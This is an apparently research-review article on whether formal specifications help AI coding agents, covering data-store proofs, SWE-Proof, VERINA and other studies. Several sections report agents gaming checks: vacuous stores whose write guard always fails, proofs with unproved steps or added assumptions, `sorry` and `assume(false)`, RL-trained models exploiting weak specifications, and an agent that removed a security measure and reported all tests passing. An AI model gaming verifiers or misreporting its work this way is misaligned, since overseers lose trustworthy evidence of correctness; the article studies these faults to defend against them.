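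Sampling is still cheaper for someone who only wants a program and is willing to trust tests. But the two programs for monotonic reads and causal consistency, which cost $83 in total, failed the adversarial scenario.

IDS can also get cheaper when it reuses what worked on a related problem. Agarwal and colleagues gave the agent a short summary of what had worked for read-your-writes when it started on read-your-writes combined with monotonic writes. All three runs succeeded, as they had without the summary, but the median cost fell from $93 to $62 and the time from five hours to three.

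### Feedback, compute or better search?

In the sampling experiment, reading the formal specification gave Codex only one more verified store than reading the English paragraph did. IDS used the same specifications to check each step and verified a store for all four properties. This suggests that a formal specification helps a coding agent most by giving it feedback while it works. An English paragraph can't provide that feedback directly, because Rocq needs a precise statement to check against.

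More computing could also explain IDS's advantage, since IDS spent about two and a half times as much as the sampling experiment on the same four properties. The results for Codex working alone count against this. On monotonic reads and causal consistency, its median runs cost $130 and $160, more than those of IDS, and none succeeded. Across all seven specifications, the median costs add up to $880 for Codex and $744 for IDS. Nobody has tested whether sampling would have worked if the extra money had been spent on about 250 candidates per property, but a large gain is unlikely because Codex is poor at selecting among candidates.

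Better search explains more of the result than feedback does. Codex alone also had Rocq's error messages but solved only two specifications, so feedback isn't enough. Without the planning agent's suggested lemmas, IDS succeeded in 5 of 21 runs, the same as Codex alone.

But the search depends on the feedback. With only "accepted" or "rejected" as feedback, IDS succeeded in one run, down from 20, even though it still had its planning agent. A plain agent with full error messages did better. There are only three runs per specification, but the drop is too large to put down to luck.

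Other experiments also suggest that feedback helps, though not all of them separate its effect from that of extra attempts. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% on the first answer to 79.7% when models could revise their work using a verifier's messages, so some of the gain may come from having more tries.

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on classical algorithms. Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny over 15 rounds of repair. For GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker open model, repair did no better than generating fresh programs with the same amount of computing, which suggests that a model has to be capable enough to use error messages.

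The content of the message matters as well. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), an agent played a text game with a fixed amount of computing. Telling it which commands it could use worked much better than telling it only that its command was invalid. Pointing to the location of the error without listing the alternatives was not enough. A text game is very different from a proof, but the result fits what happened when IDS lost its detailed messages.

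None of these experiments shows that the feedback has to come from a proof. Running the program alongside the specification's idealised store would also give an agent concrete counterexamples, though it would not guarantee that the program is correct. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this approach, which would be the most useful addition to their comparison.

### Other programs that agents have built and proved

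An agent can start from a plain-language description and still get feedback from a proof checker. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave an agent plain-language requirements for a RISC-V interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of a simple type of processor. The agent wrote the formal specifications, the program and the proofs for all 47 instructions within 30 minutes, without human help. It produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, which a tool then translated into C++.

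For an instruction that jumps to another part of a program, for example, the agent proved that the interpreter computes the right address, saves the right return address and leaves memory and the other registers unchanged. The finished interpreter passed all 265 tests, which a language model had written, and ran 98.2 million generated inputs without crashing. But the agent chose what to prove, so a misreading of the requirements could have put the same error in both the specification and the program.

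Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, which tries to find the proofs automatically, and the agent didn't finish in 30 minutes. When Dafny's solver timed out, it gave no useful explanation, and the agent kept trying variations that also timed out. Rocq showed the agent exactly which statement still had to be proved. This suggests that informative feedback helps, although it is a single comparison and the two languages differ in many other ways.

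Larger projects have had more human direction. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code, under Rinard's supervision, wrote a compiler and its Lean proofs in 34 days, totaling 38,188 lines. One failed proof revealed that the compiler generated no code for copying certain numbers from memory to a register. The agent sometimes kept trying to prove a statement that was false or very difficult, and adding a check elsewhere in the compiler often solved the problem. The planning agent in IDS makes similar changes automatically.

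Rinard did not follow the step-by-step method strictly. New features usually came well before their proofs, and the compiler was unverified for most of the project. Ordinary tests found common bugs sooner and with less effort than failed proofs did, while the proofs found rarer ones. Testing early and proving later may therefore take less effort than proving everything from the first line, at least when a person can help if a proof gets stuck.

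*Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a chapter in the guide to the proof language F*, reports even bigger programs. Agents wrote a verified memory manager for OCaml and a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web connections. Each has more than 100,000 lines, including proofs. According to the chapter, people still have to check that the proved statements match what they wanted.

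*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) shows what can happen when those statements omit a requirement. Agents wrote a collection of security software in Ada/SPARK, a language for high-reliability systems, and the prover confirmed all 49,280 conditions it had to check. But in one program for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. The proofs still succeeded because the specification didn't cover the order of those items. The error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

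Philipp concludes that an agent can achieve only what it gets feedback on. Switching from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 made no noticeable difference to quality, which Philipp attributes to the prover staying the same. The switch happened partway through the work, mainly to save money, so it wasn't a controlled test of the two models.

Proofs can also be too expensive to be worth it. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, wrote specifications for a small logic solver in Rocq and left nearly all the code and proofs to an agent. The agent was good at adding missing lemmas in other files and at finding counterexamples when a statement was false. But Spiwack estimates that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the program. The project went much faster than writing both the program and its proof by hand, but probably no faster than writing only the program by hand.

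## Programs that satisfy a formal specification without doing the job

An agent can avoid most of the work of proving a program correct by writing one that does almost nothing. A refinement proof shows that clients never observe anything the specification forbids, but it doesn't show that the program is useful to them.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a client reading an old value after a newer one. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a write reaching every replica. Trace inclusion, the property proved for the data stores, compares finite histories of reads and writes, so it covers only safety.

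### A store that never accepts a write

Agarwal and colleagues describe a causal consistency run without their usual audit. The agent produced a store whose write guard always returned false, and Rocq accepted the proof.

Suppose Ana writes 5 under the key x. Each replica checks its guard, gets false and leaves her message waiting. Anyone who reads x will always get the blank starting value.

The specification allows this because it sets no limit on how long a message can take. The idealised store could also give Ben a blank if Ana's write hadn't reached his replica yet. So for every run of the useless store, there is a run of the idealised store in which all the writes are still in transit and clients see the same thing, which is all that trace inclusion requires.

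Even Ana can get a blank when she reads x, because of the gap in the printed guard for starting values. Closing that gap wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could make the replicas refuse her reads too.

The false guard also trivialises the hardest part of the proof, which is matching each write the program applies with a step of the idealised store. This program never applies a write, so that part of the proof starts from the assumption that false equals true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the part takes only a line or so of Rocq.

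### What the audit catches

Agarwal and colleagues run a script on every finished proof to catch such programs. It uses fixed rules and no language model. The script checks that the proof has no unproved steps or added assumptions, that the specification is unchanged and that everything compiles from scratch. It then looks for five patterns based on tricks they had seen in earlier runs:

- a write function that returns a fixed constant which the specification accepts for every input
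- a read guard that always returns true, so that every read goes through
- a write guard that always returns false
- a simulation theorem about an empty domain, which is like a promise to every client of a system that has no clients
- a stub that throws away the data in each update and returns the starting state after every operation

An always-true read guard can be legitimate. The printed specification for monotonic writes has one, because that property restricts only writes. For read-your-writes, such a guard would normally make the proof fail, so it probably helps a program pass without doing the job only when combined with something else, such as a store that never changes.

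The audit made a large difference over the 21 runs on the seven data-store specifications.

| Outcome | With the audit | Without the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine program and proof | 20 | 7 |
| Unproved steps or added assumptions | 0 | 9 |
| Vacuous solution | 0 | 5 |
| Proof not finished | 1 | 0 |

Without the audit, two-thirds of the runs produced something that only looked like a verified store. The nine with unproved steps or added assumptions are easy to detect, since Rocq can list everything a theorem assumes. The five vacuous solutions are more worrying because their proofs are complete, so this check does not flag them.

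With the audit, the number of genuine stores rose from about seven to 20 because a rejected program goes back to the planning agent, which looks for another design. Filtering out the fakes would not have raised the number. The fakes were concentrated where a genuine proof was hardest. Without the audit, all three read-your-writes runs were genuine, but none of the nine runs on monotonic reads, causal consistency and labelled causal consistency were.

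On VERINA, the set of 189 small Lean tasks, the system solved 176 with or without the audit, probably because these specifications describe the result a function must return. A function that has to return a sorted list, for example, can't satisfy its specification by waiting, the way a replica can.

The audit looks for known patterns in a file, so it might miss a guard that rejects every write without simply returning false. An example is a guard that accepts only writes numbered 0, in a store where clients number their writes from 1.

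### Cheating, vacuous solutions and weak specifications

Three faults can occur, and they need different remedies. An agent can cheat the proof checker, so that there is no real proof. It can write a vacuous solution, which has a real proof but does nothing useful. Or the specification can be too weak to capture the request. A vacuous solution is always a sign of a weak specification, but programs that do plenty of work and look sensible can also satisfy a weak specification and still do the wrong thing.

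Bursuc and colleagues had to guard against cheating in their benchmark of verified coding tasks. Models could write `sorry` in Lean, which marks a step as unproved, or `assume(false)`, which lets a verifier conclude anything. They could also replace a requirement with `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. The benchmark rejects proofs that contain `sorry` or `assume(false)` and doesn't let models edit the specification. The researchers also expected models to comment out a requirement by opening a comment in the code block before it and closing the comment in the block after it, but none tried this.

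*CLEVER*, a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks by Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives a good example of a vacuous solution, taken from an older collection, FVAPPS. The task is to find the least a candidate can spend to win an election. The candidate can pay each voter a certain price, or get the vote for free once enough other people have agreed. The formal specification requires only that the answer be at least zero, be no more than the sum of all the prices, and equal zero in two simple cases. A program that always returns 0 meets all these requirements, and its proof takes a few short lines.

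Bursuc and colleagues included FVAPPS in their benchmark but reported it separately because its weaker specifications allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of the FVAPPS tasks and 17.9% of the other Lean tasks. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to weak specifications.

They also found a handful of other specifications that allowed trivial solutions, either because a language model had lost something when translating them between proof languages or because the human author had left something out. In a small random sample of successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. The models weren't cheating in these cases, because they had solved the task as written, even though it differed from the one the benchmark's builders intended.

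CLEVER also tries to prevent models from copying the program out of the specification. One of its tasks asks whether a list reads the same in both directions and has a sum no greater than a given limit. When the specification stated this as a single true-or-false expression, GPT-4o pasted the expression into its program, which made the proof trivial. Thakur and colleagues therefore wrote their specifications as logical statements that Lean can't run. With the new version of this task, GPT-4o wrote a program that didn't mirror the specification, and its simple proof failed.

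A specification can't always avoid describing how to calculate the result. One for the MD5 checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents, more or less has to, so Thakur and colleagues left that task out. Writing each specification took 25 minutes on average, plus 15 minutes for a colleague to review it.

Copying is a problem for a benchmark meant to measure reasoning, but someone who only wants a correct program may be happy with it. For the data stores, the rule about bounded state prevents an agent from copying the idealised store.

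Training can make models better at finding loopholes in specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded models whenever a Dafny program passed the verifier. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then discovered that models were exploiting weak specifications. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let models revise their answers over several turns, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the tasks and training methods differed, the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the original gain came from loopholes. Still, a high verifier pass rate isn't enough to show that a model has learned to write useful programs.

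### Requiring the store to do something

Adding a liveness requirement is an obvious way to rule out the store that never accepts a write. Convergence, the requirement that replicas agree once no messages are in transit, might look like a substitute.

But the useless store seems to satisfy the condition. Its replicas never accept a write, so after the first write a message is always in transit and the condition never applies. The stub that throws away its data also passes, because its replicas accept every message and agree with each other by all being empty.

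Requiring replicas to eventually accept every write would rule out the false guard but not the stub. To rule out both, the specification must also define what a read returns after the writes have arrived, for example a value that some client wrote to that key.

Such a requirement can easily be too strict. In the printed causal-consistency specification, a replica does not accept an old write if the value it already holds depends on that write. The old write may then wait forever, which is harmless because a newer value has replaced it. Even the idealised store would fail a rule that every write must eventually be accepted. The rule needs an exception for outdated writes and an assumption that the network eventually delivers its messages.

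Liveness can be proved for real systems. Agarwal and colleagues cite Anvil, a 2024 project that verified liveness for programs that manage clusters of machines. But proving liveness takes extra work, and none of the seven data-store proofs covers it.

Requiring one ordinary run to succeed would take less work. In such a run, Ana writes 5, every message arrives, and Ben reads 5. This check would catch the false guard, the stub and probably the constant write function. It wouldn't catch a theorem about an empty domain, where the fault is in the proof, or a store that works for two clients and then stops accepting writes from a third.

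### Trying out programs that should fail

Another defence is to test the specification itself by introducing a fault into a correct program and checking whether the faulty program still satisfies the specification. If it does, the specification is too weak.

*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) applies this to assertions, which are conditions that a program checks while it runs. Language models often wrote assertions such as `len(intervals) >= 0`, which checks that a list's length isn't negative. This is true of every list, so the assertion passes in the faulty program as well as the correct one.

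The five patterns in the audit could be used to write faulty data stores for testing the specification. For example, an author could write a store with a false guard and, if the specification accepts it, fix the specification before any agent sees it. This is better than searching for the patterns afterwards, because a fixed specification also excludes disguised versions of them.

The method finds only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to introduce. It also needs correct programs alongside the faulty ones, because a specification that rejects everything would pass a test made up entirely of faulty programs.

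### Checking in both directions

A verifier normally shows that a program's result is one the specification allows. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether the specification allows any other result, and this check doesn't depend on a list of faults.

Their example is a function that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b. Its specification says only that the result is at least a. If a is 3 and b is 5, the program returns 5, which is fine. But the specification would also allow 3, 4 or 100. The second check takes an arbitrary number that satisfies the specification and tries to prove that it equals the program's result. That proof fails, which exposes the missing requirement that the result also be at least b. (It must also be one of the two numbers, or 100 would still be allowed.)

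Zeng and colleagues applied the two-way check to three older Dafny benchmarks, and 76% of the examples in DafnySynthesis passed, compared with 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench. These benchmarks were supposed to contain good specifications, although DafnyBench wasn't designed to test whether its specifications were complete.

Some of the failures may not be real loopholes. For example, Zeng and colleagues repaired the specification of a function that swaps the first and last elements of an array by adding a line that requires the array's length to stay the same. A Dafny array can't change length anyway, so the line probably helps the check succeed without excluding any wrong program.

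The check also rejects specifications that deliberately leave a choice open. If a list contains the number 7 three times, a specification might let a search function return any of the three positions. The program returns only one of them, so the check fails because the specification allows results that the program doesn't produce.

Requiring trace inclusion in both directions would be a serious problem for replicated stores. It would catch the store that never accepts a write, because the idealised store can show Ben the value 5 and that store can't. But it would also reject one of the expert's reference stores for causal consistency, which holds back each write until everything it depends on has arrived. The printed specification is looser and allows a store to show a client an answer and then a blank where the question should be. The reference store never does this, so the two-way check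 would reject it even though it behaves better than the specification requires.

A two-way check can also pass when the program and the specification are wrong in the same way. For example, an agent that writes both can write a program that always returns 0 and a specification that requires the result to be 0. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching pairs on their new problems, at only 2.65%, and that these pairs often contained simplified programs that didn't do what the user had asked.

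An agent can make this mistake without looking for a shortcut. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models that wrote specifications for incorrect programs. When the verifier wrongly accepted a program, the specification was more often fitted to the faulty code than too weak. Fitted specifications accounted for 82% of the wrongly accepted cases for GPT-5.5. Such a specification could do very well on a two-way check.

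Zeng and colleagues therefore translate the specification back into English and compare it with the original request. In their experiments, a language model made that comparison, so the final step lacks the certainty of a proof.

CLEVER uses a stricter test, in which a model has to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. This catches specifications that are too weak or wrong, but it requires a trusted specification to begin with. The proofs are also difficult, and the best system, built on GPT-4o, completed them for only three of the 161 tasks. The models tested are old now, but *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) still describes very low success rates when models have to prove that two non-trivial specifications are equivalent.

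### Loopholes in English and in mathematics

The plain-language paragraph for causal consistency has the same loophole as the formal specification. It restricts only clients who have seen an operation, so a store where no client ever sees a write satisfies it. A person would immediately reject such a store because they know what a data store is for, but the paragraph doesn't include that information.

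A formal specification lets people find and fix the loophole with certainty. A proof checker can confirm that the useless store satisfies the specification, which proves that the loophole exists. Once the author adds a suitable liveness requirement, no store that refuses every write can satisfy it, however the agent writes the guard. Adding "the store must actually apply writes" to the plain-language description would also help, but someone would still have to judge whether each new program complied.

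The repair permanently closes that loophole, but the specification may have others, and anyone adding a requirement can also make a mistake in it.

Some of this certainty can carry over to English requests, as *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) shows with tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions. In one task, the description required an agent to keep a security measure that resets a user's session identifier, but someone had changed a test so that it passed only without this measure. The agent removed the measure and reported that all tests passed.

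SpecGuard looks for such conflicts before the coding agent starts. One agent turns the description into a Lean specification without seeing the tests, another translates the tests, and Lean checks whether any program could satisfy both. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1% of the altered tasks, compared with 39.8% for a language-model judge, and it produced a machine-checked proof of the conflict in 51.1% of them. However, it was inconclusive more often than the judge, in 34.9% of runs, and raised more false alarms on unaltered tasks, at 6.0% compared with 2.3%.

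The proof depends on an accurate translation from English. When Biyani and Dvijotham inspected 60 of the proofs by hand, they judged 52 to be faithful to the original task. In the other eight, Lean's proof of a conflict was correct, but the formal statements didn't properly represent the description and the tests. The method also covers only tasks that they can express as inputs and outputs, which excludes concurrent programs such as the replicated stores.

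## Evidence from single functions and real repositories

People usually ask coding agents for a new function or a change to an existing program, not a replicated store, and several larger studies have tested specifications on these more common tasks. In the four-property experiment, the formal specifications were both more precise and far more detailed than the English paragraphs. None of the larger studies repeats that experiment, but some vary detail and language separately, which helps show which of the two matters.

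The largest test on real software is SWE-Proof, in which Ma and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 issues from Python projects such as Django and Matplotlib.

### Turning a bug report into a specification

Each issue starts as a bug report in ordinary English, and the project's developers have already fixed it. Most of the fixes are small, and the median one adds four lines of code and changes one file.

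One report describes a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. In one histogram style, the vertical axis is too short for the histogram, so part of the plot is cut off. This happens because the function that calculates the limits of a drawn shape uses a simplified set of the shape's points. The formal specification requires the function to return nothing if there are no points. Otherwise, it must return a rectangle that contains every point and has at least one point on each of its four sides. Without the condition about the sides, a rectangle that was far too big would be acceptable.

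Verifying all of Matplotlib would be impractical, so the specification covers only the code that the fix changes. The proof assumes certain statements, called axioms, about the unchanged functions that this code calls. The axiom here is that one of these functions, used in a certain mode, returns all the points in their original order. Ma and colleagues checked their axioms by running the real functions on generated inputs.

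Ma and colleagues used language models to write four specifications for each issue. Three are formal, in Nagini (a verifier for annotated Python), Velvet (a small programming language inside Lean) and Lean. The fourth is in EARS, the structured English format. They kept a formal specification only if a model of the developers' fix satisfied it and a model of the buggy code did not. The formal specifications also had to reject versions made by deliberately changing small parts of the correct one, and they rejected about 99% of these. Few software teams could test their specifications this thoroughly.

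### Fixes that pass the tests but are wrong

Given only the bug report, Opus produced 425 fixes that passed the projects' hidden tests. Ma and colleagues then had a language model search each fix for an input it handled wrongly. A finding counted only if a new test failed on Opus's fix and passed on the developers' fix. The search found errors in 134 of the 425 fixes.

The search overturned 134 of the 425 fixes that had passed the tests, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues describe this as about a quarter of the passing fixes, but 134 is 26.8% of all 500 issues. The rate was similar when Opus first wrote its own requirements in structured English. The search then overturned either 122 or 135 of the 421 passing fixes; the paper's appendix and main results give different counts.

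A correct specification in structured English reduced the problem, but the search still overturned 89 of Opus's 489 passing fixes (18%).

With formal specifications, the average loss was only 0.9 points, but this was measured using the different check described earlier, which required a verified version of the fix to match the Python one. Three language-model judges compared the two versions and rejected only 24 of 4,987 submissions across eleven runs. Ma and colleagues don't report running the same search on the formally specified fixes, which would show how many faults the judges miss.

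### Knowing where to edit

The table shows the share of fixes that passed the hidden tests. The right-hand column covers 242 larger issues from SWE-bench Pro, a second collection.

| What Opus had besides the bug report | 500 issues | 242 larger issues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 61.2% |
| The functions and files to edit | 88.2% | 61.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% | 55.8–59.9% |
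| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 73.1% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6% | 49.2–50.8% |

A specification of a function also reveals which function to change. To isolate this effect, the second row shows Opus's results when it received the location of the fix but no specification. On the 500 issues, Opus averaged 95.1% with the formal specifications, 6.9 points more than with the location alone.

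The 6.9-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the main results give 88.2% for the location-only setting, which is lower than any of the four repeated runs by Ma and colleagues (91.4%, 93.0%, 91.8% and 93.0%). Across repeated runs, the average score rose from 85.05% with the bug report alone to 92.30% with the location and 96.45% with the Nagini specification. Of that 11.4-point gain, about 7.3 points came from knowing where to edit and 4.1 from the rest of the specification. The Velvet and Lean specifications were run only once each, and scored 1.7 and 2.9 points above the repeated average for the location alone.

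The verifier doesn't seem to explain the remaining difference. When Opus had the location and a verifier but had to write the specification itself, 89.8% to 92.4% of its fixes passed the tests, no better than with the location alone. The structured English came with no verifier and led to the highest score. An accurate description of what the code should do helped Opus pass the tests, and it didn't have to be mathematical.

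### Specifications written with the answer in view

The models that wrote these specifications had the developers' fix and the hidden tests, which writers of ordinary specifications don't have. They also considered whether a program could satisfy the specification and still fail a hidden test, and used the answer to decide how strict the specification should be. This makes Opus's high scores on those tests less surprising.

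Ma and colleagues tried to keep the specifications from giving away the fix. They removed the reference program and the proofs before showing a specification to Opus. They also screened automatically for names and file paths from the fix, and had a separate language model try to reconstruct the fix from the specification alone.

For some issues they had to relax this rule. In one, a scikit-learn function returns a list of thresholds for judging a classifier. The bug report suggests capping the thresholds at 1, but the developers set the first one to infinity, and the hidden test checks for that. Nobody could have inferred infinity from the report, so the specification had to mention it to match the test.

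Ma and colleagues made such exceptions for 17 of the Nagini specifications, 37 of the Velvet ones and 11 of the Lean ones. If Opus failed all of these issues without the specification and solved all of them with it, they would account for 3.4 points of Nagini's 11.2-point gain over the bug report alone, 2.2 of Lean's 10.2 and 7.4 of Velvet's 9.0. So the exceptions could explain most of the gain for Velvet, but not for Nagini or Lean. The English specifications needed no exceptions and still scored highest, which also suggests that these leaks had little effect.

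The leakage check doesn't fully answer the objection, because a specification can leave out the code of the fix and still contain the diagnosis. The Matplotlib report describes a problem with an axis, while its specification describes a rectangle around every point. Someone writing that specification before the bug was fixed would first have to find the cause, which may be most of the work. The scores of 94% to 96% therefore show what Opus can do with a specification written after the bug was fixed, but they are much weaker evidence of what a team would gain by writing specifications for its own open issues.

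### Larger changes

On SWE-bench Pro, the formal specifications brought no gain. The issues there come from Ansible, Open Library and the web browser qutebrowser, and the average fix changes about 146 lines across 3.4 files. The bug reports are hardly any longer than those in the first collection, so Opus had to make changes about ten times as large from nearly the same amount of explanation.

With a formal specification, it solved 55.8% to 59.9% of the issues, slightly fewer than the 61.2% it solved with the bug report alone. With only 242 issues and one run per setting, a difference this small could be due to chance. The structured English specifications raised the score by 12 points, which is less likely to be due to chance.

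A hint of this already appeared in the smaller issues. A Nagini specification added 4.8 points over knowing the location alone when the fix touched a single file, but nothing when it touched more than one.

Ma and colleagues suggest that a formal specification draws the agent's attention to one part of a large change. This is consistent with their SWE-bench Pro results, where the Nagini specifications cover only 1.2 functions per issue, while the average fix changes about nine. An English description can cover more with little extra effort. For a one-line Django fix that clears an object's identifier after deletion, the English version requires the fix to work when the identifier has a different name and to avoid sending an extra query to the database. None of the formal versions includes either requirement.

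The formal specification also meant more work for Opus, which may have hurt its results. Opus usually wrote a verified version of the fix as well as the Python one, whereas with the English specification it only had to write the Python one. When Opus had to write its own specification, whether formal or English, it did about ten points worse than with the bug report alone. Testing it with a formal specification but no verifier would help separate the effect of the extra work from that of the narrow coverage.

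Formal specifications can't express some changes. Ma and colleagues left out 22 issues because their fixes didn't alter any value the code computes. Most of these fixes renamed something or moved it to another file.

Hidden tests are also much less reliable on the larger issues. Of the 148 fixes that passed with only the bug report, the search for counterexamples found faults in 106, or 72%. The English specification helped Opus pass the tests, but the search still found faults in 57% of the fixes that passed.

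### Specifications that the agent writes for itself

Having Opus write its own formal specification made no difference to how many of the 500 smaller issues it solved. Four runs with Nagini averaged a quarter of a point below the score for the bug report alone, a difference well within chance.

The quality of the specifications is part of the reason. In a separate test, Opus had to write only a specification and a small program that satisfied it. In each of four Nagini runs, the verifier accepted the program for at least 499 of the 500 issues. But language-model auditors found only 56% of the specifications acceptable, on average across the three formal languages. Most of the rejected ones covered only part of what the issue required. Across the four Nagini runs, 118 issues got an acceptable specification every time, 139 never did, and the other 243 sometimes did.

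Opus's fixes were more likely to pass the hidden tests when its specifications were good. The specification failed the audit for 92% of the fixes that failed the tests, compared with 51% of those that passed. The auditors judged the specifications without seeing the fixes or their test results. Some issues are harder than others, which probably explains part of the link. Opus also often produced a successful fix even though its specification failed the audit.

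In about three-quarters of the Nagini runs that required both a verified program and a fix, Opus began editing the repository before the verifier had accepted anything. Formal work done after the fix can't guide it much. Opus worked in the same order when Ma and colleagues supplied the specification, but the results improved in those runs. This suggests that Opus benefited mainly from reading a correct specification, and only a little from proving things about it.

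An experiment from September 2026 tested a coding agent that had formal tools but no formal specification. A programmer asked Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to write software in Rust for Zstd, a compression format with a detailed public standard in English. The programmer used 26 versions of the prompt for the same basic task. One added no instruction, and most of the others named a testing or verification method. The programmer ran each version 80 times at each of two effort levels, and mainly measured the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

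No method stood out, and the prompt with no extra instruction did better than average. Naming Verus in the prompt gave the worst overall result, and naming Lean was also below average, though the programmer warns against reading much into the exact order. When the agents used these tools, they mostly proved simple facts about arithmetic that had little to do with where the bugs were. For example, one Verus proof assumed that three numbers were within certain limits and then concluded the same thing.

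The agents' tests had a similar weakness. Zstd requires some data to be written in reverse order, which agents often got wrong. Some agents tested this with data that reads the same in both directions, so the faulty code passed. Kani, a model checker for Rust, caught a significant bug in one of 160 runs.

Every agent in this experiment worked from the same English standard, so the experiment didn't compare a formal specification with an English one. It does show that having a proof tool doesn't make an agent prove the right things. The data-store system described earlier avoided this problem because an expert had already written the statement to be proved.

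### Proving single functions correct

For small programs with a supplied specification, the main obstacle used to be proving the code correct. In their 2025 benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues gave nine language models formal specifications, mostly for single functions, and asked for code with a proof. The headline success rates, which count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model, given five attempts on most tasks, solved 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean.

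The differences between languages remain when the tasks are the same. Bursuc and colleagues translated many tasks between languages, and on the versions of one collection, VERINA, the combined rates were 87% in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean. Dafny and Verus search for the proof automatically, but Verus also requires a proof that numbers stay within the machine's limits. In Lean, the model has to write the proof itself.

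Bursuc and colleagues found that adding plain-language descriptions to the prompt made no significant difference, but this finding comes only from the VERINA tasks in Dafny and Verus. With the descriptions, the average success rate of the nine models fell from 63.2% to 60.9% in Dafny and from 21.2% to 19.1% in Verus. GPT-5's rate fell about eight points in each language, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose three points in Dafny and almost six in Verus.

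English may still be useful. Every model had the formal specification, so the test doesn't show how well they would have done with English alone. The scoring was also unlikely to show a benefit from English, because a task counted as solved once the checker accepted a proof of the formal specification. If the English led a model to include something the specification left out, the program would be better but its score would stay the same.

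Coding agents have since become much better at these proofs. In 2025, the best single model solved 15% of the 189 VERINA tasks in Lean. In the 2026 tests by Agarwal and colleagues, Codex solved 136 (72%), Claude Code solved 149 (79%) and their own system solved 176 (93%). These agents had both the English description and the formal specification. The English probably helped little, since it made no difference in Dafny and Verus, but nobody tested the agents without it. The improvement more likely came from newer models and many more rounds of feedback, since the 2025 models got the checker's messages only a handful of times per task.

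Success on VERINA doesn't carry over to harder programs. The same two agents, working alone, solved only two of the seven data-store specifications.

### When plain rules are enough

A complete list of requirements can help even if a computer can't check a program against it. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, studied small Python functions whose written requests left out unusual cases. For example, one function limits a number to the range between a lower and an upper bound, but its written request doesn't specify what should happen if the lower bound is larger than the upper.

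Haeri and Ghelichi had a language model write each function from the request alone. A second model then wrote tests, and the first model used any failures to repair its code. They changed only what the test writer received, and they judged the final code with separate tests that no model could see. On the eight main tasks, 30 of the 48 first drafts had bugs.

| What the test writer received | Faulty drafts caught (of 30) |
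|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 |
| The request, with instructions to plan the tests case by case | 2 |
| The request, with instructions to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 |
| The missing rules, in one plain paragraph | 27 |
| The missing rules, as a checklist with one test per rule | 30 |

After repairs, 100% of the programs were correct with the checklist, compared with 60% when the test writer was only told to look for edge cases. A plain paragraph stating the same rules did almost as well as the checklist, so most of the benefit came from the rules themselves.

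Without the rules, the test writer sometimes guessed wrong and made the code worse. In one task, a duration of exactly one hour should have been written as "1h", but the tests required "1h 0m 0s", and the repair step changed the code to match. On three tasks with less obvious rules, tests written without the rules rejected correct programs 33% of the time, while tests written from the rules never did.

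The method depends on someone knowing the rules. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught 6 of the 30 faulty drafts. When they added a wrong rule that allowed the bug, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of the 87 tests checked for the wrong answer. Rules that a model inferred from the request gave only part of the benefit, because they mostly repeated the normal cases.

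On eight tasks where the difficulty lay in a well-defined algorithm, listing the rules made no difference. The models had submitted 45 valid programs, and none had a bug. The algorithms were probably just easy for these models, since a clear definition doesn't always lead to a correct program. Codex failed on monotonic reads and causal consistency even though the data-store specifications were exact.

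### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from who supplied the requirement and what they knew. SWE-Proof's specifications drew on a finished fix, and Haeri and Ghelichi had worked out the missing rules before the experiment began. In both cases, the specification gave the model information the original request lacked, and the results improved. When models had to produce the specification or the rules themselves, they had no new information and gained little or nothing.

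This also matters for the data-store comparison, where the formal specifications were far more detailed than the paragraphs. SWE-Proof is a fairer comparison because its English and formal specifications are about equally long, with a median of 106 lines for the English and 100 to 151 for the formal versions. The English did slightly better on ordinary tests, so a careful English description might well have helped Codex as much as the Rocq definitions did.

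Task size matters because a formal specification helps only with the parts it covers. It can fully describe a small function, and a data store with seven functions is still manageable to specify. When a change spans several files, much of what can go wrong lies outside the specification, and a proof about one function doesn't reveal mistakes elsewhere.

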